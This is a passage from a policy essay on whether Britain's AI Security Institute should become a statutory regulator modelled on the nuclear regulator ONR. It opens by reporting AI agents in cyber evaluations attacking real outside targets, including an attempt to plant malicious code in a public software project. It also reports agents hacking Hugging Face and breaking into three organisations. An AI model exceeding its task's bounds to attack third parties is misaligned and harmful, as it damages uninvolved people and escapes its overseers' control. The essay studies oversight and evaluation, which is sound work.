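AISI counted 19 such actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, although it said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

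AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could work as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters. The agents had not broken out of their test environment. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%).

These rates describe one evaluation under unusual conditions. In some runs AISI had set the task up wrongly, so the agent believed it could not succeed within the rules. The instructions also did not tell agents not to target outsiders. But some agents did so even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended, and AISI could not be certain whether they knew their targets were real.

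AISI took three days to notice the behaviour, which began on 25 July. Nothing was monitoring the agents as they worked, so AISI found the problem through its general security monitoring. It stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and had published its account by early August.

#### Who supervises the tester

In this episode AISI resembled a nuclear licensee more than a nuclear inspector. It was running a hazardous activity, had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable, and admitted that it had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved. A licensee would have to justify such a judgement to ONR, but AISI had no outside regulator to tell it that its judgement was out of date.

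AISI also handled most of the aftermath itself. It investigated the incident, told the platform and the people affected, paused its highest-risk cyber tests and decided what to change. It promised tighter control of internet access, live monitoring of tests and better checks on their design. On 1 October it reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made these changes with the NCSC's support and could resume most of its evaluations.

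EDF had to persuade ONR to let it restart Hunterston B. The NCSC helped AISI improve its security, but AISI did not need the NCSC's permission to resume testing, so its own leaders could decide when the improvements were good enough. They had reason to be careful because a second incident would have damaged AISI's reputation, but they were also under pressure to hurry because every week without testing left the government knowing less about new models.

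In August AISI said it intended to work with METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, on an independent review, but the two had not yet agreed what it would cover. In October AISI published its own study of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Anthropic carried out a separate analysis.

AISI would look better if the model were mainly to blame, and Anthropic would look better if the test were. AISI's first report nevertheless acknowledged that the institute's own choices had partly enabled the behaviour. The two organisations' analyses are useful if they agree on something that reflects badly on both. Otherwise, someone without a stake has to choose between them, so METR's review is more valuable than either, provided that METR can see the full records and publish its findings.

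Ministers formally supervise AISI but rely on it for much of their technical advice about AI. A Cabinet Office official who wanted to question the design of a cyber test would probably have to ask AISI how such tests work. Leung's position as both the AI Taskforce's security adviser and AISI's vice-chair adds to the difficulty. The NCSC is probably the best-placed body in government to check AISI's work because it has its own cyber security expertise, but as AISI's partner it would sometimes be reviewing measures it had helped to design.

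Parliament has begun to ask about such incidents, though not specifically about AISI's. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan about the OpenAI agents that hacked the company Hugging Face in July. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what reporting requirements applied and whether voluntary commitments from developers were still enough.

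Narayan said in October that the government would amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to help protect organisations from AI-powered threats and loss of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The changes would include reporting serious incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, replied that reporting was still under consideration and might apply only to operators of essential services, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. A duty that narrow would not cover a developer testing its own model, and probably would not cover AISI either.

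## Whether the AI institute should take the regulator's form

ONR and AISI differ in almost every part of their design.

| | ONR | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Public corporation under the Energy Act 2013 | Part of a government department, with no Act of its own |
| Sponsor or parent department | Department for Energy Security and Net Zero | Cabinet Office |
| Source of money | Charges to industry (94% of income in 2025/26) | Taxes |
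| Power over companies | Can refuse permission, stop dangerous work and prosecute | None |
| Access to evidence | Legal right to enter sites, see documents and question people | Voluntary agreements, plus models that anyone can download |
| Work done in-house | Most assessment; staff take about 72% of operating costs | Most testing; staff probably take less than half of the budget |
| Who signs the judgement | An inspector with authority from the Chief Nuclear Inspector | AISI publishes findings in its own name, and no legal decision follows |
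| What it publishes | Assessment reports with reasons for decisions | Selected test results and research |

Taking AISI out of its department and giving it power over AI developers are separate choices. ONR has both independence and power, but a body can have independence without power. The Office for Budget Responsibility, which forecasts Britain's public finances, has its own Act and a legal right to government information, but no power to change taxes.

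### What became of the 2024 promises

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). The King's Speech that July made a similar commitment. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, planned a bill on large language models that would also have made the institute an "arm's length government body", according to eWeek. That phrase can mean anything from an agency that is legally part of its department to a body with its own statute, so it did not settle how much protection from ministers the institute would get.

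The government never introduced the bill. In July 2025 an MP asked whether it planned to give AISI statutory powers, and the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). When a peer asked about binding regulatory functions that October, Baroness Lloyd of Effra described AISI's job as scientific research, in an answer that Parallel Parliament also reproduces.

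Regulation at the point of use suits a product such as diagnostic software, because a health regulator can check the software before hospitals rely on it, but it does not work for a model that causes harm before anyone outside the company uses it. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test, so there was no user for an existing regulator to protect.

Ministers gained a power under the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to make regulations on AI safety, mainly to deal with illegal AI-generated content. Rough found that they had not used it by October. Narayan said that month that the government would "legislate wherever necessary", but Polo told ITPro that Narayan's announcement included no new regulatory power and no timetable.

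### Competing proposals for a regulator

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called on 14 September 2026 for an AI bill and a single regulator. It wanted an oversight body "with teeth" that would cover the entire AI supply chain, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. That is a much wider job than AISI's, which has not included bias since the government removed it from the remit in 2025. A regulator concerned with human rights would have to deal with bias. Turning AISI into this regulator would therefore mean hiring many people with different skills, and might distract the existing staff from their work on cyber attacks and weapons.

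The House of Commons committee that had struggled to arrange a meeting with AISI that summer proposed a narrower plan. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in Britain's protection against AI risks. These include no legal right to examine models, no independent checks on developers' safety claims, no compulsory incident reporting and no power to stop a release.

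A House of Commons select committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Ministers would decide how much risk the public should accept, AISI would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules. The regulator could pause dangerous training, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service.

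ControlAI, a campaign group, would instead make AISI itself the regulator. It would be independent but sponsored by the technology department, which the government has since abolished. ControlAI also drafted a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September. The government declined to support the bill but was "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks, according to Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

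The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, has been more cautious. It thought Britain might eventually need a regulator for the most advanced AI models, but that safety standards and the science of AI risk were still immature. One option it discussed was to give ministers interim powers and leave the regulator to a later bill.

By the start of December the government had adopted none of these plans. On 30 November Burnham told MPs that he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he offered developers AISI's help with independent evaluation and asked them to be open about risks. The Budget had added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but none of these measures changed AISI's legal status.

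### Ministers who promote AI also control its tester

The usual argument for a separate statutory body starts with a conflict of interest. The Cabinet Office is responsible for both AISI and the spread of AI across the civil service. Suppose it planned to give officials an assistant built on a new model, and AISI found that a hidden instruction in an email could make the model send out private files. A minister could tell AISI to hold back the result until after the launch, and AISI has no statute like ONR's to forbid the order.

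AISI's publications so far show little sign of this kind of pressure. It published an account of its own failed cyber tests. In late November its leaders warned in de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, that "current safety techniques have significant limitations", quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. A government that only wanted to promote AI would not have welcomed that warning. But AISI published the letter at Burnham's request, and a Prime Minister who disliked its conclusions could have kept it private.

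The best argument against separation is that AISI gains speed and influence from being close to ministers. Burnham quoted its letter to MPs on the day it came out. Separation would also take time. ONR became a separate corporation about six years after Stone's review. In about a year, AI models went from failing every expert-level challenge in AISI's cyber tests to succeeding in most attempts. The Institute for Government, writing about the break-up of DSIT, warned that dismantling departments can cost hundreds of millions of pounds and creates uncertainty for staff. Moving about 100 people would be far cheaper, but they have already been through one reorganisation in 2026.

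This is a good argument against quickly copying ONR's whole form, but a weak one against legal protection. Parliament could forbid ministers from directing or delaying individual evaluations while leaving AISI's staff where they are. That would deal with the email example without a new headquarters or board. Making AISI a separate corporation would not by itself remove the conflict of interest, since the department that promotes nuclear power now appoints most of ONR's board.

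### Access that others can withdraw

AISI's access to models depends on people it does not control. In September 2026, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked American developers to keep new models from AISI, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. An American official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the request, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. By 11 October the Trump administration had reversed it, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

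The interruption was short and partial. De Zoete told a parliamentary committee that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and credited the institute's "trusted relationships" with developers. Even so, decisions in Washington determined whether AISI could do its main job.

A legal right to test models would help only in some cases. ONR's powers work because a reactor in Somerset cannot move, so its owner has to satisfy ONR or leave it switched off. Most leading AI developers are in the United States and China, so Britain's main leverage over them would be access to British customers.

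Suppose a developer earns £50 billion a year, 4% of it in Britain, and Parliament bars it from launching a model here until AISI has tested it. Missing two months of British sales would cost at most about £330 million, and less if customers kept paying for the older model. A developer that merely found the tests inconvenient would probably cooperate. A developer under an American order not to share the model would skip the British launch, because defying its own government could put much more of its income at risk. A right to test would therefore have been useful if Anthropic had preferred not to share Mythos 5.1, but probably not if the White House had told it not to.

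Such a rule also would not cover a model that a developer used only in its own laboratories abroad. The committee wants controls on training and internal use, which could bind a company working in Britain but would be hard to enforce against one in California.

Opponents of compulsion also worry about losing companies' trust. In May 2026 a minister praised AISI as one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies, according to Westminster Brief. A law could require a developer to hand over a model, but the developer's engineers might then volunteer less about the weaknesses they suspected. This worry has some support from nuclear regulation, where one of Fingleton's dutyholders dropped a manufacturing method without asking the regulator. But the UK HPR1000's designers answered ONR's queries despite its powers, and they had a strong reason to answer fully because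 they needed its acceptance.

The committee's plan for a separate regulator is partly an attempt to gain regulatory power while keeping companies' trust in AISI, but it may not fully achieve both. When AISI finds a way round a model's safeguards, it can tell the company, which fixes it. If AISI had to pass the finding to a regulator that could delay the release, the company would have the same reason to be guarded as if AISI were the regulator. If AISI did not pass it on, the regulator would decide without the best evidence. The bill would need to specify which findings AISI must pass on, perhaps only those that a developer had failed to fix by a deadline.

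### Pay and official secrets

Pay was a large part of the case for making ONR independent. AISI competes for staff with much richer employers than those in the nuclear industry, so the same argument should apply more strongly to it.

Freedom over pay is less urgent for AISI than it was for the short-staffed nuclear inspectorate. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argue in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has brought top technical people into government despite paying less than the private sector. Raising the pay of 60 specialists by £100,000 each would cost £6 million, about 9% of AISI's £66 million budget. AISI could probably afford that, but it would need permission, which ministers could grant without a new Act. A statute would make the freedom harder to take away.

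ONR's experience suggests that AISI could leave the civil service and maintain its ties to the security services, on which it relies for staff and expertise, because the Official Secrets Act still binds ONR's staff and ONR regulates security at civil nuclear sites.

A harder problem is the national security exception that a statute for AISI would almost certainly contain. The exception in ONR's Act is narrow in practice because most of ONR's work concerns ordinary safety. AISI studies cyber attacks, weapons and loss of control, so if Parliament copied the Act's wording, a minister could plausibly claim that the exception covered almost any of AISI's findings. Some secrecy would be justified, since it would be reckless to publish a working method for making a weapon. A better rule might let ministers withhold dangerous details but not the fact that a model had failed a test.

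### The missing licence fees

ONR can charge its licensees because they need its permission to operate. AISI has no licensees, and a developer asked to pay for a voluntary test could decline it. AISI could not fund itself through charges without a licensing system or a compulsory levy.

Developers could afford to fund AISI. Its £66 million budget, split equally between six developers, would cost each £11 million a year. Anthropic has drafted a US bill that would cover, among others, developers earning more than $500 million a year from AI, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). For a company just above that threshold, £11 million would be roughly 3% of its AI revenue, and for the largest developers it would be trivial.

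Charging developers would still leave gaps in AISI's funding. A Chinese developer that publishes its model's weights may have no British business to bill, yet AISI needs to test its models because anyone in Britain can download them. With only six developers paying, AISI would also lose a sixth of its income if one left the British market.

Tax funding therefore suits AISI better than fees like ONR's, and AISI could be established in statute without charging them. The main weakness of tax funding is that a government can cut it after an unwelcome finding. A budget fixed for several years would protect AISI from that more directly than fees would.

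### Regulator or technical support organisation

When ONR assessed the UK HPR1000, the vendor wrote the safety case, GRS made an independent calculation and ONR decided whether to accept the design. When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, its role was closest to that of GRS, since it supplied an independent test. Anthropic decided whether to release the model, and no outside body had ONR's role.

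AISI describes its work in similar terms. Its December 2025 report gave decision makers data and was not intended to recommend policy, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*. AISI's testers needed minutes to find a general way around one model generation's safeguards, and several hours for the next. A regulator would have to decide whether several hours was long enough, but AISI left that decision to others.

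This favours the committee's plan over ControlAI's. If AISI both tested and approved models, its leaders might hesitate to publish a result that made an earlier approval look careless. ETSON's rule against self-assessment also supports separating the two roles, but the French merger shows that not all nuclear countries consider separation necessary.

The comparison with GRS is also imperfect, because ONR ordered GRS's calculation and had to act on it, whereas AISI chooses many of its own questions and has no customer with the power to act. AISI's role is changing. Burnham said AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. A body that writes standards and tests models against them does part of a regulator's job, even without legal powers.

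Other parts of nuclear regulation transfer less well to AI. An inspector can weigh the £5 million pump against the harm it would prevent because the licensee can estimate how often the accident would happen. AISI can measure how often a model completes a simulated attack, but the harm also depends on how many people try, whom they attack and how good the defences are. An AI regulator could use something like ALARP as a qualitative test, though it would lack the decades of good practice that nuclear inspectors rely on when the estimates are poor.

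AI models also change faster than reactor designs. ONR spent five years assessing the UK HPR1000, while AISI was testing an improved version of Mythos Preview a month after the first. A regulator that assessed every version in that depth would approve models that developers had already replaced. But ONR can order a licensee to shut down a reactor, whereas nobody can recall a model once people have copied its weights. A regulator can control such a model only before its release, so a hold point is more valuable in AI than at a power station.

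The burden of proof, which in nuclear regulation lies with the licensee, may be the hardest thing to copy. AISI wrote in its November letter that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. A regulator that followed ONR's approach would have to stop such systems until somebody produced that evidence. Anthropic's draft bill would instead put the burden on the government. The US Commerce Department could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk, through one of three listed dangers, of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage.

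Given the same uncertain evidence, the model would be kept off the market under ONR's rule but released under Anthropic's. Parliament would have to choose one of these rules, or something in between, before it could sensibly decide which body should enforce it. The committee recognised part of this when it put the lack of any definition of acceptable risk first on its list.

### Whether contracted evaluators could be independent

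If AISI is closer to a support organisation, a future regulator could buy tests from other organisations as well as from AISI. It could set up a framework like ONR's, with lots for cyber attacks, biology, safeguards and loss of control, and have AISI write the specifications. AISI would be a good intelligent customer because its staff build and run such tests themselves, whereas ONR's inspectors had to judge GRS's melted-core calculation without being able to repeat it.

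AI evaluators would find it harder to stay independent than nuclear consultancies, which also sell to other industries. Only a few companies buy evaluations of the most advanced models. Suppose an evaluator earns £10 million a year, including £2.5 million from each of three developers. If it angered one of them, it could lose a quarter of its income, and a £200,000 contract from the regulator would not make up for that.

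ONR's method of declaring conflicts job by job would not help much, because nearly every experienced evaluator would have a conflict to declare. Separate offices and computers would not remove the commercial pressure. It would be better for developers to pay into a common fund and for the regulator to choose who tests which model. The regulator could also limit the share of an evaluator's income from any one developer. A 10% limit would exclude the evaluator in the example until it found other customers, so the regulator would have to offer enough work to keep such firms in business.

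Evaluators depend on developers for access to models as well as for money, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard that independent evaluators have no guaranteed access. A developer could punish a critical evaluator by giving the next model to someone else, even if public money paid for all the tests. The regulator would therefore need a legal right to send in an evaluator the developer had not chosen. Anthropic's draft bill would require evaluators registered with the US Commerce Department to review each large developer regularly and to report certain imminent dangers within 72 hours. Registration makes it easier to exclude a bad evaluator, but a developer that could pick from the register would still have some influence over the firms on it.

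Contracting also creates safety risks. In 2026 Anthropic found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cyber tests. The models had reached the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, according to Mondaq. A regulator that contracted out such tests would have to specify in the contract who controls the internet connection and who monitors the agents. AISI's failure in July shows that in-house testing carries safety risks too, but contracting adds the risk that the two organisations misunderstand each other.

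Foreign public institutes might be the nearest equivalent to GRS. Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up bodies like AISI, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. They do not depend on developers for income, and Britain could ask one of them to repeat a disputed test. However, an American order that kept a model from AISI would probably keep it from them too.
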